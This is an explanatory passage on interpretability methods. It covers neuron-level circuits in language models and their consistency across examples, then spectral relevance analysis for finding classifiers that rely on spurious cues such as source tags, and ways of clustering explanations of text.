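Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues report that people improved classifiers in this way when the training data were biased or differed from the texts the classifier was later used on. The method suits these classifiers well, for reasons that don't apply to a neuron in the middle of a language model. Thirty word clouds are few enough to read, and each feature depends on one short phrase per text. The features also feed into a linear layer, so switching one off changes each class's logit by exactly that feature's contribution, at least until the retraining.

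### Circuits averaged over prompts

Many researchers look for circuits, small sets of components that together carry out a task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched for circuits of single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to translate the activations into more interpretable features, because many believe single neurons mix too many concepts to be useful for finding circuits.

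They used a version of RelP that holds the attention weights constant and halves the relevance at gates. For each type of verb-agreement sentence, they averaged the scores over 300 pairs, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and kept the neurons with the highest averages. They then replaced the activations of all other neurons with their means over the dataset and measured how much of the logit difference between "are" and "is" remained:

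$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{none})}$$

Here $m$ is the average logit difference, and "none" means that every neuron is set to its mean activation. For example, if the difference is 5 for the full model, 1 with no neurons intact, and 4.6 for the circuit, then the faithfulness is $(4.6 - 1)/(5 - 1) = 0.9$. They also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's neurons to their mean activations, which should bring the difference close to $m(\text{none})$.

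About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect results on both measures, on sentences not used in the ranking. This count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two neurons. With RelP, neurons did about as well as the features of sparse autoencoders. The attention layers kept working normally throughout, so the result doesn't mean that 200 neurons can do the task alone.

For a harder task, Arora and colleagues traced how the model answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For this question, they found 257 neurons with high relevance and picked out 23 whose descriptions made sense, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting one neuron from the "say a capital"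 group made the model name the state instead of its capital.

Such a circuit describes a task only if the model uses much the same neurons each time. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this with five models and six tasks, including addition and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of components as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the components that occurred in at least half of these. They used both RelP and a method based on Integrated Gradients:

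| | Heads and feed-forward layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit, RelP (median) | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| The same, Integrated Gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |
| The same, Integrated Gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and layers hardly changed across examples, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing its own. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits of all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were feed-forward layers. Circuits of neurons were specific to their task, but few of the neurons recurred across examples.

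The low figures for neurons may exaggerate the inconsistency. The models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, so the top 10% contains at least 22,900. If a few hundred neurons account for most of a prediction, as in the verb-agreement sentences, the ranking of the others is close to arbitrary, as it was for most attention heads in the patching tests. But Li and Subramani also tried smaller circuits, down to the top 1%, and neurons still recurred much less often than heads and layers.

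The choice of method also had a large effect. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and layers had an overlap of 0.23 (the number of shared components divided by the number of distinct components across both), whereas the circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56 under Integrated Gradients alone. It is therefore risky to assume that a circuit found by one method shows how work is divided among the model's components.

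Even a correct average of each component's relevance can mislead about how components act together. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons in attention heads by an average LRP estimate of how much changing them would raise the logit of the correct answer. On a translation task, they changed some of the top 16 neurons one at a time, and a few of these changes lowered the logit. The best setting for one neuron also depended on the setting of another. They therefore used the ranking only as a starting point and adjusted the set of neurons and the size of each change step by step. After this, changing 64 neurons or fewer was usually enough to make a model perform a task without examples or instructions.

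### Spectral relevance analysis

If a model solves a task in several ways, averaging explanations over all inputs mixes those ways together. Clustering inputs with similar explanations separates them. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) does this for images with a method called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

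The first step is to compute a relevance map for every image of a class. The second is to shrink all maps to the same size by adding up the relevances within each cell of a grid. This makes maps of photographs with different shapes comparable and speeds up the later steps. The experiments used a 20 by 20 grid, and other sizes from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.

The third step builds a graph in which each map is a point. Two maps $i$ and $j$ have a link, $w_{ij} = 1$, if either is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the other, and otherwise $w_{ij} = 0$. The number of neighbours is the logarithm of the number of maps. From the links we compute the graph's Laplacian,

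$$L = D - W$$

where $W$ contains the $w_{ij}$ and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each map's number of links.

The fourth step reads the number of clusters from the eigenvalues of $L$. For any list of numbers $v$, one per map,

$$v^\top L\,v = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)^2$$

This is zero if $v$ has the same value for any two linked maps. If the graph has two separate groups, we can choose the value for each group independently, so two eigenvalues are zero. In general, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate groups.

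Real clusters usually have a few links between them. Suppose there are six maps in two groups of three, and all maps within a group have links to one another:

| Links between the groups | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| one | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 |

With one link between the groups, only one eigenvalue is exactly zero, but the jump from 0.44 to 3 still indicates two clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues look for such a jump, called an eigengap. They rescale $L$ to compare classes with different numbers of images. A standard clustering algorithm then assigns each map to a cluster using the eigenvectors.

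Finally, a person looks at the images and heatmaps in each cluster. The method found four clusters for photographs of horses. In one, the relevance fell on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other equipment. In the other two, it fell on a source tag, a line of text in the corner that named the photograph's origin. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. The classifier was an older, patch-based type, not a neural network.

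The researchers confirmed the explanation by editing photographs. The classifier no longer recognised a horse after they removed the tag from its photograph, and it classified a car photograph as a horse after they added the tag. The usual performance figures did not reveal this reliance on the tag, since the classifier's average precision on horses was 80.5%, close to the 81.6% of a neural network that ignored the tag.

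People had already noticed the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, so this case shows that SpRAy can recover a known flaw. SpRAy also revealed a flaw that manual inspection of heatmaps for all 20 classes had missed. The neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the borders that a program had added to make the photographs square. These borders were mostly plain blue because of the sky. Changing how the program filled them strongly affected the network's output.

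The user of SpRAy chooses the class, the propagation rule, the map size and the number of neighbours. The user also has to decide whether a cluster is a flaw, since nothing in the algorithm's output marks the groups for source tags as less valid than those for riders. A cluster may also reflect only where something is in the picture. The source tag formed two clusters because it falls in different grid cells in upright and wide photographs, although the classifier used it in the same way in both. A tag at a random position in every photograph might not have formed a cluster.

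### Clustering explanations of text

Text makes the problem of position worse. Suppose a classifier recognises three complaints, and LRP gives these relevances to their words:

| Text | Relevances by position |
|---|---|
| refund please | 3, 0 |
| I want my refund | 0, 0, 0, 3 |
| money back now | 1.5, 1.5, 0 |

If we pad the shorter lists with zeros and compare the lists position by position, the distance between the first two texts is 4.2 and the distance between the first and the third is 2.1, even though only the first two share the word "refund". Shrinking the lists would not help much, because a word can occur anywhere in a text.

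One solution is to use a list with one entry for each word in the vocabulary, as Arras and colleagues did for their linear classifier. The first two texts then have a distance of zero. This method would probably group together the newsgroup posts that LIME explained by "Posting" and "Host", because those words are the same in every post. But it treats "refund" and "money back" as unrelated. The relevance-weighted sums of word embeddings from the same study would bring such phrases closer together, though they may also group texts by subject even when the model treats all the texts the same way.

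Another solution is to add up the relevance of each internal component over the tokens and cluster the totals. Every text then has one entry per head or neuron, so the tokens of different texts don't need to be aligned. But in the results on circuits, heads and layers vary so little between examples that they might not separate different strategies, while neurons vary so much that every text might look different.

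The user can also name the parts of a text in advance. Lapuschkin and colleagues did something similar for a network that plays the video game Breakout. Because the ball and paddle move, they located each object in every frame, then divided the mean relevance of its pixels by the mean for the whole frame. During training, the ball gained relevance first, then the paddle, and later the gaps at the sides of the wall through which a good player sends the ball. For emails, the parts could be the subject line, greeting, body and signature. Measuring the relevance of each part would reveal that a classifier relies on signatures, but not that it relies on an unexpected word in the body.

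A suspicious cluster of texts needs the same kind of check as the source tag, whichever representation the user chooses. If a group of posts seems to depend on a header, deleting the header from those posts should change the model's predictions, and so should adding it to other posts.
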